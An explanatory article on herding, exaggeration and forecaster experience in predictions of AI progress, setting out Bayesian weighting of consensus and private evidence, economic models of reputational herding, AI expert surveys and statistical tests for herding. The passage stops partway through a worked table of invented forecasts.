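# Herding and Forecaster Experience in Predictions of AI Progress

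## What herding and experience mean in a forecast

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It usually gives the year by which machines will manage some task, or the chance that they will manage it within a set period, such as ten years. Governments, companies and researchers plan around timelines, and forecasters can nearly always look up what others have predicted. Some may move towards the prevailing view, which economists call herding, because being wrong alone is worse for them than being wrong along with others. Others may move away from it to get noticed, which economists call exaggeration or anti-herding. Economists have looked for both habits among stock analysts and economic forecasters, and have asked whether newcomers behave differently from veterans.

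Anyone who surveys researchers about AI timelines gets answers from doctoral students and from people with thirty years in the field, and has to decide how much weight to give each answer. If one group mostly repeats what it has heard, a hundred of its answers contain much less information than a hundred answers from people who worked the question out independently.

To define herding in forecasts, we need a benchmark for what a forecaster would have said with no wish to please or impress anyone. In everyday use, and in much of economics, "herding" covers any case of many people doing the same thing at about the same time. That definition is too loose for forecasts, because a thousand researchers might all shorten their timelines in the month after an impressive new system comes out, and each might have a good reason.

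### A worked example

Suppose that published forecasts put some AI milestone an average of 20 years away. That average is the consensus, though a median would also work. One forecaster has her own evidence, perhaps from experiments in her laboratory, and based on that evidence alone, she would predict 8 years. Her private information is whatever she knows or has worked out that the consensus does not yet reflect. It need not be secret. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, note that forecasters seem to see the same public data and interpret them through different models, so the private part may be the model.

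Suppose also that she has reason to trust the two figures equally. Her honest forecast, the one that best combines the consensus with her private information, is then the midpoint, 14 years. She is herding if she publishes 17, which is closer to the consensus than her honest forecast, and exaggerating if she publishes 11, which is further from it. A herder can still look like a dissenter, because 17 is below the consensus of 20.

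The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule. Ottaviani and Sørensen start with a belief that everybody shares about the quantity in question, a bell curve centred on some value. Each forecaster then receives a private signal, equal to the truth plus a random error that also follows a bell curve. Both the shared belief and the signal have a precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a source with small typical errors has a high precision. With the consensus standing in for the centre of the shared belief, the best combination is

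honest forecast = (v × consensus + t × private estimate) / (v + t)

where v is the precision of the consensus and t the precision of the private estimate. When v and t are equal this reduces to (20 + 8) / 2 = 14. The combined forecast has precision v + t, which makes it more reliable than either ingredient: if each has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 years, the combination has one of about 7. No other way of combining the two gives a smaller average squared error.

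Herding and exaggeration can then be seen as mistakes of weighting. If the forecaster publishes 17, she has put three quarters of the weight on the consensus when it deserved half. If she publishes 11, she has put only one quarter on it. An outsider sees the published number but not the precisions that determine the correct weights, so the number alone doesn't show whether she herded or exaggerated.

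| Precision of her own evidence, relative to the consensus | Honest forecast | Publishing 17 | Publishing 14 | Publishing 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 17 | honest | exaggeration | exaggeration |
| Equal | 14 | herding | honest | exaggeration |
| Three times | 11 | herding | herding | honest |

A bold forecast is one that lies far from the consensus, whatever the reason. Somebody with very good evidence ought to be bold.

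Real forecasts may not fully meet the formula's assumptions. The average of published forecasts is an imperfect substitute for a shared starting belief because it may already reflect other people's herding. The formula also assumes that the errors in the shared belief and in the forecaster's own estimate are independent. If her estimate of 8 years rests partly on test results that the other forecasters had already taken into account, she counts those results twice and lands too far from 20. She might also overrate her own work and publish 11 in good faith. That would still be exaggeration, because the definition depends only on the weights, whatever her motive. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) describes motives for both herding and exaggeration: a wish to seem well informed pulls forecasts towards the consensus, and a contest for attention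 pushes them away.

### Agreement without copying

Forecasters may agree because they copied each other or because they read the same papers. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters who share a starting belief, see the same public information and report honestly will publish identical forecasts unless they also have private information.

Forecasts that vary less than outcomes are no better as evidence of herding. Honest forecasts must also vary less, because they leave out whatever nobody could foresee. With equal precisions, as in the example, their variance is exactly half that of the outcomes. Ottaviani and Sørensen complain that the popular press often treats this smaller variation as a sign of herding.

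Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other’s*, tried to separate the influence of stock analysts on each other's earnings forecasts from the effect of shared news. They estimate that for each cent by which one analyst's new forecast exceeds another's latest figure, the other revises upwards by 0.21 to 0.36 cents in response. Yet they found no support for the idea that career worries make analysts herd or do the opposite. Influence therefore need not be herding in the strict sense, since the second analyst may be treating the first one's number as evidence, as she should under the formula above.

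A group can lose information even when each member reasons soundly. Suppose ten forecasters are in the same position as the one above, each with separate evidence that points to 8 years and is as precise as the consensus. All ten honestly publish 14, so a reader who averages their forecasts also gets 14. But someone who knew the consensus and all ten private estimates would compute (20 + 10 × 8) / 11, or about 9 years. The plain average is five years later because it counts the consensus ten times. A reader who knew how much weight the forecasters gave the consensus could recover the 8 by doubling 14 and subtracting 20, but readers seldom know the weights. This is the reason to ask people for an independent view, meaning a forecast they make from their own reasoning before they adjust for what others think.

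The loss grows if each new forecaster treats the latest average as fresh evidence, because the old consensus is then counted again in every round. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, a study of earnings forecasts, cites a theoretical result by Eyster and Rabin (2014) that, in a broad class of settings, people who imitate heavily have some chance of settling on a wrong belief in the long run. The study randomised what information each forecaster could see, which isolates herding more cleanly than inferring it from agreement afterwards.

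### Where AI forecasts come from

AI forecasts reach the public mainly through surveys of researchers, standing panels, forecasting platforms and public statements. These channels differ a good deal in how much forecasters see of other people's views and in whether anyone will know what they predicted.

The best-known surveys of researchers are the rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who have published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is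 itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether such machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives 2042 as the corresponding year for the newest round, which ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026.

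The wording of a question matters when looking for herding, because a consensus exists only for a particular question. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of every occupation, which sounds similar to HLMI, the 50% year was 2116. The format of the question also made a large difference for HLMI itself. Respondents who named a year for each of three set probabilities put even odds 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set years put them 34 years away. A researcher who said 2060 would have been close to one of these figures and far from the other. The single settled number in the worked example is therefore somewhat idealised.

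ESPAI respondents answered through a private link, and the invitations promised to anonymise the results, so respondents had little reason to give answers that would impress colleagues. They could still easily find the consensus because the invitation emails linked to earlier rounds.

Unlike these surveys, standing panels question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see how an individual's views change. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold are designed to produce a consensus from many people's predictions, and they reward accuracy through scoring rules or market prices. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tracks the Metaculus median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for systems with roughly human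 ability across a wide range of work. Language models drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed and checked it. The median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

Other forecasts are public statements made under the forecaster's own name. Sarma and colleagues count leaders of frontier AI laboratories among those who expect AGI within one to four years. These leaders may also have investors to persuade, a kind of motive that Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out of their model. A very short timeline from a company head might be an honest reading of unpublished results or salesmanship, and readers can't tell which from the date alone.

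### Four things that go by the name of experience

"Experience", like "herding", has several meanings. Used here without a qualifier, it has its ordinary meaning of time in the field. People also use it to mean age or career stage, often using the year someone began a doctorate as a proxy. Standing is a separate concept, which researchers usually measure by citations. Practice at forecasting means having made predictions, seen how they turned out and learned from the errors.

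A person can have one of these kinds of experience without the others. A physicist who moves into machine learning at fifty has a long career and perhaps thousands of citations, but no years in the field. A doctoral student of 25 may have several hundred scored predictions on a forecasting platform. Superforecasters, whom researchers select for their outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, have more practice than almost anybody but may have no special knowledge of AI.

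Some studies combine different senses of experience. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants could qualify with at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions. The first criterion measures time, while the second is closer to a measure of standing, though a prolific newcomer could meet it and an engineer with ten years in a laboratory might not.

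Grace and colleagues kept time in the field, PhD start year and citations separate. They warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", and only 7.6% of them said they had given a great deal of thought to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. A researcher can evidently spend many years in the field with very little practice on this question.

Someone who has barely thought about a question has little private information, so t in the formula is small and the honest forecast is close to the consensus. If the consensus is 20 years and her own guess of 8 years has one ninth of its precision, she should forecast 18.8 years. A group of newcomers clustered around 20 might therefore be weighting their evidence correctly. To show that they were herding, one would need evidence that they had more private information than their forecasts reflected.

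### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Forecasters need feedback to improve with practice, and on the largest questions about AI they have had almost none. A stock analyst soon learns whether she was right about a company's earnings, but a researcher who predicted in 2023 that HLMI would come in 2047 may have to wait decades to find out. Sarma and colleagues name the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field, and add that experts have no track record in predicting AGI, however well they know the systems.

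The main statistical tests for herding use forecast errors, which nobody can compute until the outcome is known. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, evaluators also need the outcome, because they revise their opinion of a forecaster's talent after comparing it with the forecast. Any effect that an AI timeline has on someone's reputation today happens before the outcome is known.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was honest. If the milestone in the worked example arrives after 11 years, the forecaster who exaggerated looks best, and the one who honestly said 14 looks a little worse. A forecast is honest if it reflects the evidence available at the time, and this can be judged only over many forecasts.

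People may not agree on when AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. In it, 22.3% said AGI already exists and 3.9% said nobody can build it. The poll is small, but disagreement like this would make any scoring of AGI timelines contentious.

Forecasts of narrower milestones are easier to score. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment website, and the pooled answers gave all but six of them at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. Those forecasts can be checked one after another as their dates arrive, but a good score on them probably wouldn't reveal much about the accuracy of someone's HLMI date. Sarma and colleagues point to a tournament on existential risks in which superforecasters and subject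 specialists still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. They read this as a sign that skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones.

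## Why newcomers might copy the consensus or depart from it

Economists have several models of why forecasters copy each other or go their own way, and these models make different predictions about newcomers. Avery and Chevalier (1999) expect young managers to be cautious and older ones to exaggerate. Prendergast and Stole, in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), expect roughly the reverse. Both pairs assume that managers want to look able, but they make different assumptions about how much a young manager knows about her own ability and what her audience sees.

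The models describe investment managers, stock analysts and economic forecasters, so applying any of them to AI researchers is an inference, and some of the models fit poorly.

### Copying because the others may be right

In the simplest explanation for copying, forecasters want only to be right and have no career motive. In 1992 Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how people with this aim can end up repeating one another and ignoring their own evidence, which economists call an information cascade. As Ottaviani and Sørensen explain in their 2000 comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, people in a cascade decide one after another, each has private evidence of limited strength, and each sees what earlier people decided but not the evidence behind it.

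Suppose researchers take turns publicly predicting whether AI will pass some milestone within ten years. The odds start out even, and each researcher's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first researcher follows her evidence. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own. Either way, both answers match the researchers' evidence, so listeners can work out what that evidence was.

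Suppose the first two researchers said yes, and the third researcher's evidence points to no. She knows of two pieces of evidence for yes and one for no, which leaves a 70% chance that yes is right, so she says yes. She would have said yes whatever her evidence was, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was in, so he says yes too, and so does everyone after him.

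If the first two people disagree, the next two start again from even odds. Across all possible sequences, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, and adding more people does not lower that figure. If a hundred researchers instead privately wrote down what their own evidence suggested, the majority would almost never be wrong.

A researcher with very good evidence can break a cascade. After two yeses the chance of yes is about 84%, so she will follow her own evidence if it is more reliable than that. Experience matters here only because it affects the strength of a researcher's evidence and her place in the queue. A newcomer usually has weaker evidence and more predecessors, so she will tend to copy, but a veteran with the same evidence and place in the queue would copy too. Someone in a cascade still publishes her honest forecast, so she is not herding in the strict sense,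 even though her forecast doesn't reveal her own evidence to others.

Cascades are also less likely when people can give finely graded answers. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reports that they rarely occur in asset markets where prices adjust continuously and traders can invest any amount. AI timelines are finely graded too, so a forecaster who moves from 20 years to 19 reveals something about her evidence that a yes or no would hide. If the comparison with asset markets holds, cascades are more likely on questions like "will it happen by 2030?" than on questions that ask for a year.

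### Agreeing in order to look able

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains why managers might copy others even when copying makes their decisions worse. In its model, managers care about what the labour market thinks of their ability, not whether the investment pays.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, manager A decides whether to invest, and then manager B does. Each has received a private signal, good or bad, about whether returns will be high or low. Able managers receive informative signals and the others receive noise, but nobody knows which type a manager is. Once the returns come in, employers revise their opinion of each manager based on both decisions and the result. The key assumption is that able managers' signals are correlated, so these managers tend to be right or wrong together. Opposite signals therefore make it more likely that at least one manager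 is not able.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let half of all managers be able, let all able managers see the same signal, and let that signal be right three times in four. High and low returns are equally likely. A has invested, and B's signal is bad. As long as employers believe that both managers act on their signals, they will rate B's chance of being able as follows:

| | Returns show B was right | Returns show B was wrong |
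|---|---|---|
| B agreed with A | 64% | 50% |
| B disagreed with A | 50% | 17% |

B loses no more from being wrong along with A than she gains from being right alone. When their signals conflict, she thinks high and low returns are equally likely, so her expected rating is 57% if she invests like A and 33% if she follows her own signal. If employers eventually realise that B always copies A, they learn nothing from her decision and her rating stays at 50%, but she keeps copying because that is still better than 33%.

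Ottaviani and Sørensen object that this result doesn't require correlated signals. Scharfstein and Stein had restricted the starting odds so that a manager's signal alone gives no information about her ability, which in a symmetric version of the model means even odds. If high returns instead start out 60% likely, B will copy A even if their signals are independent. When A's signal is good and B's is bad, the two cancel out and B still thinks high returns are 60% likely. She copies A because employers will think better of her if she seems to have received the signal that turns out to be right. The objection makes the case for herding more general, because herding no longer depends on able people making the same mistakes.

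Scharfstein and Stein's model does not include experience, since both managers start with the same reputation and know equally little about their own ability. To predict how newcomers behave, we have to add the assumption that they know the least about their ability. In *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a more recent model of decision makers in firms, people with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less. This prediction depends on reputation rather than years of experience, so a well-known newcomer should be freer to dissent than an obscure veteran.

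In the same model, herding is more likely when experts have highly correlated information. AI researchers read the same papers and test the same systems, so their information probably is correlated. However, Scharfstein and Stein's effect requires better forecasters to share their errors more than worse ones do, and it isn't obvious that they do.

### Forecasters who know how good they are

Trueman (1994), writing about stock analysts, dropped the assumption that forecasters don't know their own ability. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's simplified version, analysts know exactly how able they are. The able ones report what they know, and the others try to pass for able.

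Suppose half of all analysts always know whether a company's earnings will rise, the other half know nothing, and everyone starts out thinking a rise is 60% likely. The able analysts predict a rise 60% of the time, as often as one happens. The others do best by predicting a rise 80% of the time. A forecast of a rise is more likely to be correct, but a correct forecast of a fall is more impressive because fewer ignorant analysts make it. When an ignorant analyst predicts a rise, the forecast is right 60% of the time, and observers then see a 56% chance that the analyst is able. A forecast of a fall is right 40% of the time, and that chance is then 83%. The two effects balance, because either forecast gives an average of 33%. So the analysts who repeat the popular forecast too often are those who know they have nothing to add.

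Avery and Chevalier's model lies between Trueman's and Scharfstein and Stein's, because managers partly know their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen work out how confident a manager must be to stop copying. In the two-manager example, the starting odds are even and able managers all see the same signal. Employers think B has a 50% chance of being able, but she has private reasons to think the chance is higher. If she puts it at 60%, contradicting A brings her expected rating to only 43%, even if employers come to share her opinion of herself, so she is better off copying. If she puts it at 80%, contradicting A brings her expected rating to 67%, and she is better off doing so. The threshold is two thirds. It falls to about 53% when the signals are independent and right three times in four, so shared errors lead some moderately confident people to copy when they otherwise wouldn't.

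If people learn how good they are through experience, newcomers will be cautious and veterans outspoken. This learning can also produce less useful dissent, because some managers with no particular reason to think they are able will contradict a predecessor to appear confident.

The prediction depends on people learning about their ability from experience. This is doubtful for AI timelines, because hardly any long-range forecasts have reached their target dates. A researcher with twenty years in machine learning may know that she is a good researcher without knowing whether she is a good forecaster. Under the model, she should then be as cautious as a newcomer, unless she takes her success in research as a sign of forecasting skill.

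### When the audience understands the incentive

In the model of Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), a forecaster may move her forecast toward the consensus even if nobody has spoken before her. She does not know her own talent, and her audience will judge it by comparing her forecast with the outcome. The forecaster in the earlier example has evidence for 8 years, faces a consensus of 20 and would honestly forecast 14. If the audience assumes she is honest, it can infer the 8 from her 14. But she expects the milestone after about 14 years, so she expects evidence for 8 to look rather inaccurate. She would like the audience to think her evidence pointed to 14. A forecaster with that evidence would honestly publish 17, so she publishes 17.

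In general, her published forecast gives her own evidence the square of the weight it has in her honest forecast, here a quarter instead of a half. The gap between the two forecasts is widest when her evidence is about as good as the consensus. A newcomer whose evidence is only a ninth as precise as the consensus would honestly say 18.8 and publish 19.9, a shift of about one year instead of three. The people who know least should therefore not be expected to herd the most, because they have so little information to hold back.

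Shading her forecast towards the consensus works only if the audience takes the forecast at face value. An audience that expects the shading will correct for it, which gives her a reason to shade further, so no rule that reveals her evidence exactly can be stable. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that vaguer statements can be stable. In their simplest case, the forecaster says only whether her evidence points earlier or later than the consensus. If the consensus and her own evidence each have a typical error of 10 years, a sensible audience would take "earlier" to mean about 14.4 years. Such statements are correct on average, which removes the bias towards the consensus, but forecasters whose evidence points to 8 years and to 19 years now say the same thing. In another possible outcome, the forecast contains no information at all.

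Real audiences are probably somewhere between trusting and fully alert, and Ottaviani and Sørensen think that some shading can persist if forecasters also care about accuracy. Forecasters report honestly again if the audience commits in advance to judging forecasts only by the size of their errors. The argument also depends on forecasters not knowing their own talent. A talented forecaster has better evidence, so her honest forecasts lie further from the consensus on average, and if she knows she is talented, she can advertise it by exaggerating her distance from the consensus.

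### Prizes and publicity

Ottaviani and Sørensen's other model is a contest in which only the closest forecast wins. A contestant wants to be right when few others are. Most forecasts lie near the consensus, so moving a little further from it than her honest forecast hardly lowers her chance of being right and noticeably reduces the number of people she would have to share the prize with. Everyone reasons in this way, and they settle on giving their own evidence the weight

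(√(t² + 4vt) − t) / 2v

where v is again the precision of the consensus and t that of the private evidence. With equal precisions this is 0.62, when the honest weight is 0.5. The table compares the contest with the other situations for two forecasters who both have evidence for 8 years against a consensus of 20.

| What the forecaster wants | Evidence as precise as the consensus | Evidence one ninth as precise |
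|---|---|---|
| The smallest error | 14.0 years | 18.8 years |
| To look well informed to a trusting audience | 17.0 | 19.9 |
| To look well informed to an alert audience | "earlier", read as 14.4 | "earlier", read as 17.5 |
| To win a contest | 12.6 | 16.6 |

In the contest, the poorly informed forecaster exaggerates by 2.2 years and the well-informed one by 1.4. The model assumes that everyone in a given contest has equally good evidence, so these figures compare a contest among novices with a contest among experts. They still suggest that novices drawn to AI forecasting by prizes or rankings could look bold without knowing much.

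*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all have the same information. In the model, employers pay them for accuracy and for the publicity of having made the best forecast, which forecasters must share if several of them were right. Forecasters paid only for accuracy would all publish the expected value, while those paid only for publicity would spread their forecasts across the possible outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability.

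A hundred forecasters might all agree that a milestone has a 40% chance of arriving in 20 years, a 25% chance each of arriving in 15 or 25, and a 5% chance each of arriving in 10 or 30. If they compete for publicity for being right, forty will say 20, fifty will say 15 or 25, and ten will say 10 or 30, because this split gives each forecaster the same expected share of the publicity. A reader might think the five who said 10 years hold a distinct view, though they believe the same as everyone else. When employers also pay for accuracy, the forecasts move closer to the middle, and the people whose pay depends most on publicity make the most extreme ones.

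Laster and colleagues point out that the business press celebrates the winner of a forecasting survey and has good reasons not to name the worst performers, so forecasters risk little by making a long-shot prediction. They also mention a rival explanation, the "Rolodex hypothesis", which holds that an extreme view attracts attention whether or not it is correct, because journalists want a dependable optimist or pessimist to call. This seems to fit AI timelines better, since forecasters can be quoted now for giving an extreme date but can't yet win publicity for having been right about a date in the 2040s.

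Neither the contest model nor the publicity model includes experience, so their implications for newcomers depend on who wants attention. A doctoral student with no following may need it badly, but so may a consultant who has promoted herself for thirty years. Laster and colleagues add that forecasters have less need to make their forecasts differ on purpose when they already hold different opinions, as AI researchers clearly do.

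### Quick to learn, then slow to change

Prendergast and Stole study one manager who keeps adjusting her investment in the same project as evidence comes in. She wants people to think she learns fast. At first she exaggerates her own information, but later she becomes too conservative and does not change her investments when new information warrants it. Prendergast and Stole stress that this result comes purely from observers learning about her competence, not from a reward scheme that makes risk attractive or unattractive.

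A fast learner has good early evidence, so she can move her forecast a long way in response to it, and others imitate her by making large moves too. But a fast learner should also have been nearly right the first time. Someone who makes a large revision later admits that her early evidence was poor, so people avoid doing so. A researcher whose honest estimate is 14 years might publish 11 as her first forecast, then stay close to 11 some years later even though new results point to 18.

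Prendergast and Stole's model seems to fit AI timelines better than the models in which the audience waits for the outcome. As Ottaviani and Sørensen describe it, observers in the model never see the true state of the world and judge the manager only by her decisions. People who judge AI forecasters today likewise have little besides the forecasts themselves. The model also counts experience from a person's first public decision, not from her first job. If the comparison is sound, a sixty-year-old professor who has never published a timeline counts as a "youngster", and a thirty-year-old forecaster with a well-known prediction from 2020 may already be a "jaded old-timer".

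The old-timers are cautious about departing from their own earlier statements, not from the consensus, so when opinion moves quickly their caution can leave them far from the consensus. A veteran who in 2020 predicted AGI in 2070, in line with the Metaculus median at the time, and has since moved only to 2060 would now be far from the consensus. Judged by that distance, she would look bold, though she had hardly reacted to the news. So a finding that older forecasters are further from the consensus would not by itself decide between Avery and Chevalier's account and this one.

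### Learning from the years one has lived through

Newcomers might also differ from veterans without any strategic motive. People may give too much weight to the history they have seen for themselves and too little to what they know only from books or records.

A field might advance by one unit a year for 25 years and then by four units a year for five. A newcomer who arrived at the start of those last five years has seen an average advance of 4 units a year, while a veteran of all thirty years has seen an average of 1.5. If a milestone is 60 units away and each extrapolates from personal experience, the newcomer expects it in 15 years and the veteran in 40. New events also change the newcomer's forecast more. One further year with an advance of ten units would raise the newcomer's average by 1 and the veteran's by less than 0.3.

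If the fast pace lasts, the newcomer is right, and the veteran is relying on years that no longer help her predict progress. If it was temporary, the newcomer has given it too much weight. Either can report exactly what they believe and still miss the honest forecast.

Some evidence from investors fits this account. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, studied mutual fund managers during the technology bubble, using age as a proxy for investment experience. Around the peak, younger managers held more technology stocks than older ones, relative to their funds' style benchmarks, and only the younger managers chased trends. Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer also treat younger investors as more impressionable, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *When Younger Investors Overreact to News, Others Feel It*. However, young fund managers could also have career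 reasons for chasing trends, so Greenwood and Nagel's result does not show that inexperience alone was responsible.

People who entered AI since the early 2020s have seen little except fast progress, which on this account should give them short timelines. Because they started at about the same time, they would also agree with one another without copying, and their agreement could easily look like herding.

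### What would count against each model

The table lists the models in the order above. Most of the models do not include experience, so several of the table's entries about newcomers rest on an added assumption.

| Model | Main assumptions | Prediction for newcomers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information cascades: Banerjee; Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch | People want only to be right, and see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them | They copy if they come late with weak evidence, as veterans would | Late forecasters with weak evidence still follow it after a run of identical answers |
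| Scharfstein and Stein | Nobody knows their own ability, and able people share errors | They copy, if they are the people with most to prove | Newcomers dissent as readily under their own names as they do anonymously |
| Trueman; Avery and Chevalier | People know something about their own ability, and learn more over a career | They copy at first and dissent once they know they are able | Forecasters with proven records copy as much as unproven ones |
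| Ottaviani and Sørensen, reputation with a trusting audience | Forecasters do not know their talent, and the audience takes forecasts at face value | They shade towards the consensus, but only slightly if their evidence is weak | Outcomes fall, on average, on the consensus side of the forecasts |
| Ottaviani and Sørensen, contest | Only the closest forecast wins, and everyone has equally good evidence | They exaggerate, and more so if all contestants are poorly informed | Outcomes fall, on average, further from the consensus than the forecasts do |
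| Laster and colleagues | Everyone has the same information, and pay depends on accuracy and publicity | They depart from the consensus if they need publicity more than veterans do | The people who gain most from publicity stay closest to the consensus |
| Prendergast and Stole | Observers judge a series of public decisions without seeing the truth | They exaggerate at first and later resist new evidence | First forecasts are cautious, and people revise more freely the longer they have been on record |
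| Lived experience | People overweight the years they have seen themselves | They sincerely expect recent conditions to continue | People who entered the field in slow years and in fast years give the same forecasts |

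## How herding is measured, and what the tests need

To choose between these models, a researcher has to detect herding without seeing the forecaster's private evidence. Economists have built four main measures from what outsiders can see: the forecast, the consensus and, eventually, the outcome. They have used these measures mostly to study stock analysts and economic forecasters.

The forecaster in the earlier example can illustrate all four. The consensus is 20 years and her own evidence points to 8, both with a typical error of 10 years, and her honest forecast is 14. Let b be the distance of her published forecast from the consensus, divided by the distance of her honest forecast from the consensus. If she herds by publishing 17, b is 3/6, or 0.5. If she exaggerates by publishing 11, b is 9/6, or 1.5.

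### Agreement compared with error

The weakest measure compares how wrong forecasters are with how much they disagree:

error-to-spread ratio = typical error of the average forecast / typical distance of individual forecasts from that average

Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, calculated this ratio for about 2,800 companies between 1987 and 2004. It was about 7 for companies in the European Union, 10 for large American companies in the S&P index, 20 for British and Japanese companies and 40 for all the American companies. Guedj and Bouchaud argue that rational analysts would disagree about as much as they err, which would give a ratio near 1, and that only copying can explain such high figures. They reject the explanation that analysts agree because they all use the same information, since the errors were so large that the information must have been ambiguous.

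But people can share ambiguous information. In a large group of honest forecasters, the ratio equals the square root of v/t, where v is the precision of the consensus and t is the precision of each person's private evidence. The ratio is 1 if the two are equally precise, 3 if the private evidence is one ninth as precise, and 10 if it is one hundredth as precise. It would also be 3 if the two were equally precise but everyone halved the distance between their forecast and the consensus. So we can't tell from a ratio of 3 alone whether people are herding or have weak private evidence.

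A low ratio doesn't rule out copying either. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, simulated agents who learned from experience whether to use their own information or pool guesses with ten peers. When most agents were well informed, most learned to pool, yet the ratio stayed fairly close to 1. It peaked at around 5 when forecasting ability varied most. They compare that peak with the figures from real markets, but they use squared errors and count each agent's own error. Their 5 therefore corresponds to only 2 on Guedj and Bouchaud's scale.

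### Distance from the consensus

Researchers can also measure how far each forecast lies from the consensus and compare the averages for newcomers and veterans. This needs no outcome, so it works for forecasts about the 2040s. However, Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, show that the distance depends on the quality of people's evidence as well as on what they do with it. With v, t and b as above, their result is

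typical distance = b × √(t / (v(v + t)))

An honest newcomer whose evidence is one ninth as precise as the consensus will typically be 3.2 years from it. A veteran whose evidence is as precise as the consensus would typically be 7.1 years away if she were honest, but only 3.5 years away if she halved that distance. She would then look slightly bolder than the newcomer, even though she is herding and the newcomer is not. Similarly, Chen and Jiang found that abler stock analysts were further from the consensus but exaggerated less.

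To separate the two influences, Chen and Jiang measured ability by how often a person's forecast was on the same side of the consensus as the outcome. Shading or exaggerating a forecast changes its distance from the consensus but not its side, so strategy doesn't affect this score. With normally distributed errors, the veteran would be on the correct side 75% of the time and the newcomer 60%. A researcher could then compare the distances of people with similar scores. But calculating the scores requires outcomes, so this method loses the main advantage of distance, which is that it can be measured without them.

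### The slope of outcomes on forecasts

An honest forecaster has already used everything she knows, so nothing she knew at the time should predict her error. If outcomes regularly fall further from the consensus than her forecasts do, she has been holding back. If they regularly fall closer to it, she has been exaggerating. To measure this, researchers collect many forecasts with known outcomes and fit a line:

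outcome − consensus = constant + slope × (forecast − consensus) + random error

The slope is 1/b. In the example, outcomes will on average be 6 years below the consensus, because 14 is the best estimate from the evidence. If the forecaster publishes 17, which is 3 years below the consensus, the slope is 6/3, or 2. If she publishes 11, which is 9 years below, the slope is 6/9, or about 0.67. Honest forecasts have a slope of 1. Chen and Jiang use an equivalent test that regresses the forecast error on the distance from the consensus, where honest forecasts have a slope of zero.

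The slope suits questions about experience because it isolates b. A newcomer and a veteran who both halve their distance from the consensus will have a slope of 2, no matter how much their evidence differs. Chen and Jiang also let the slope vary with an analyst's characteristics, which shows whether b changes with experience.

Weak evidence makes the slope harder to estimate. Suppose b is 0.5 and a researcher wants the estimate to be two standard errors away from 1. This takes about 16 resolved questions if the forecaster's evidence is as precise as the consensus, and about 144 if it is one ninth as precise. The questions also need to be independent. Collecting more answers to the same question doesn't help, because the outcome and the consensus are the same for everyone who answers it, and so the left-hand side of the equation is too.

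A single slope can hide opposite behaviour on either side of the consensus. When Chen and Jiang plotted errors against distance from the consensus, the relationship was V-shaped, because analysts exaggerated their differences from it when they were more favourable and understated them when they were less favourable. AI forecasters might likewise treat unusually short and unusually long timelines differently, so a researcher should fit each side separately. Even a slope of 1 doesn't show that a forecaster has no motive to distort, because the motives to herd and to exaggerate can cancel out in the model of Marinovic and colleagues.

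### Counting overshoots

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, proposed a statistic, S, that uses only the direction of forecast errors. S is the average of two shares: the share of forecasts above the consensus that were also above the outcome, and the share of forecasts below the consensus that were also below the outcome. An honest forecast has an even chance of being too high or too low, so S should be about 0.5. Herding lowers S, and exaggeration raises it.

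Here are six invented forecasts by one person, in years until each milestone.

| Milestone | Consensus | Her forecast | Outcome | Side of the consensus | Overshot the outcome on that side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 15 | above | no |
| B | 8 | 9 | 6 | above | yes |
| C | 6 | 8 | 11 | above | no |
| D | 12 | 13 | 18 | above | no |
| E | 20 | 17 | 13 | below | no |
| F | 9 | 7 | 8 | below | yes |

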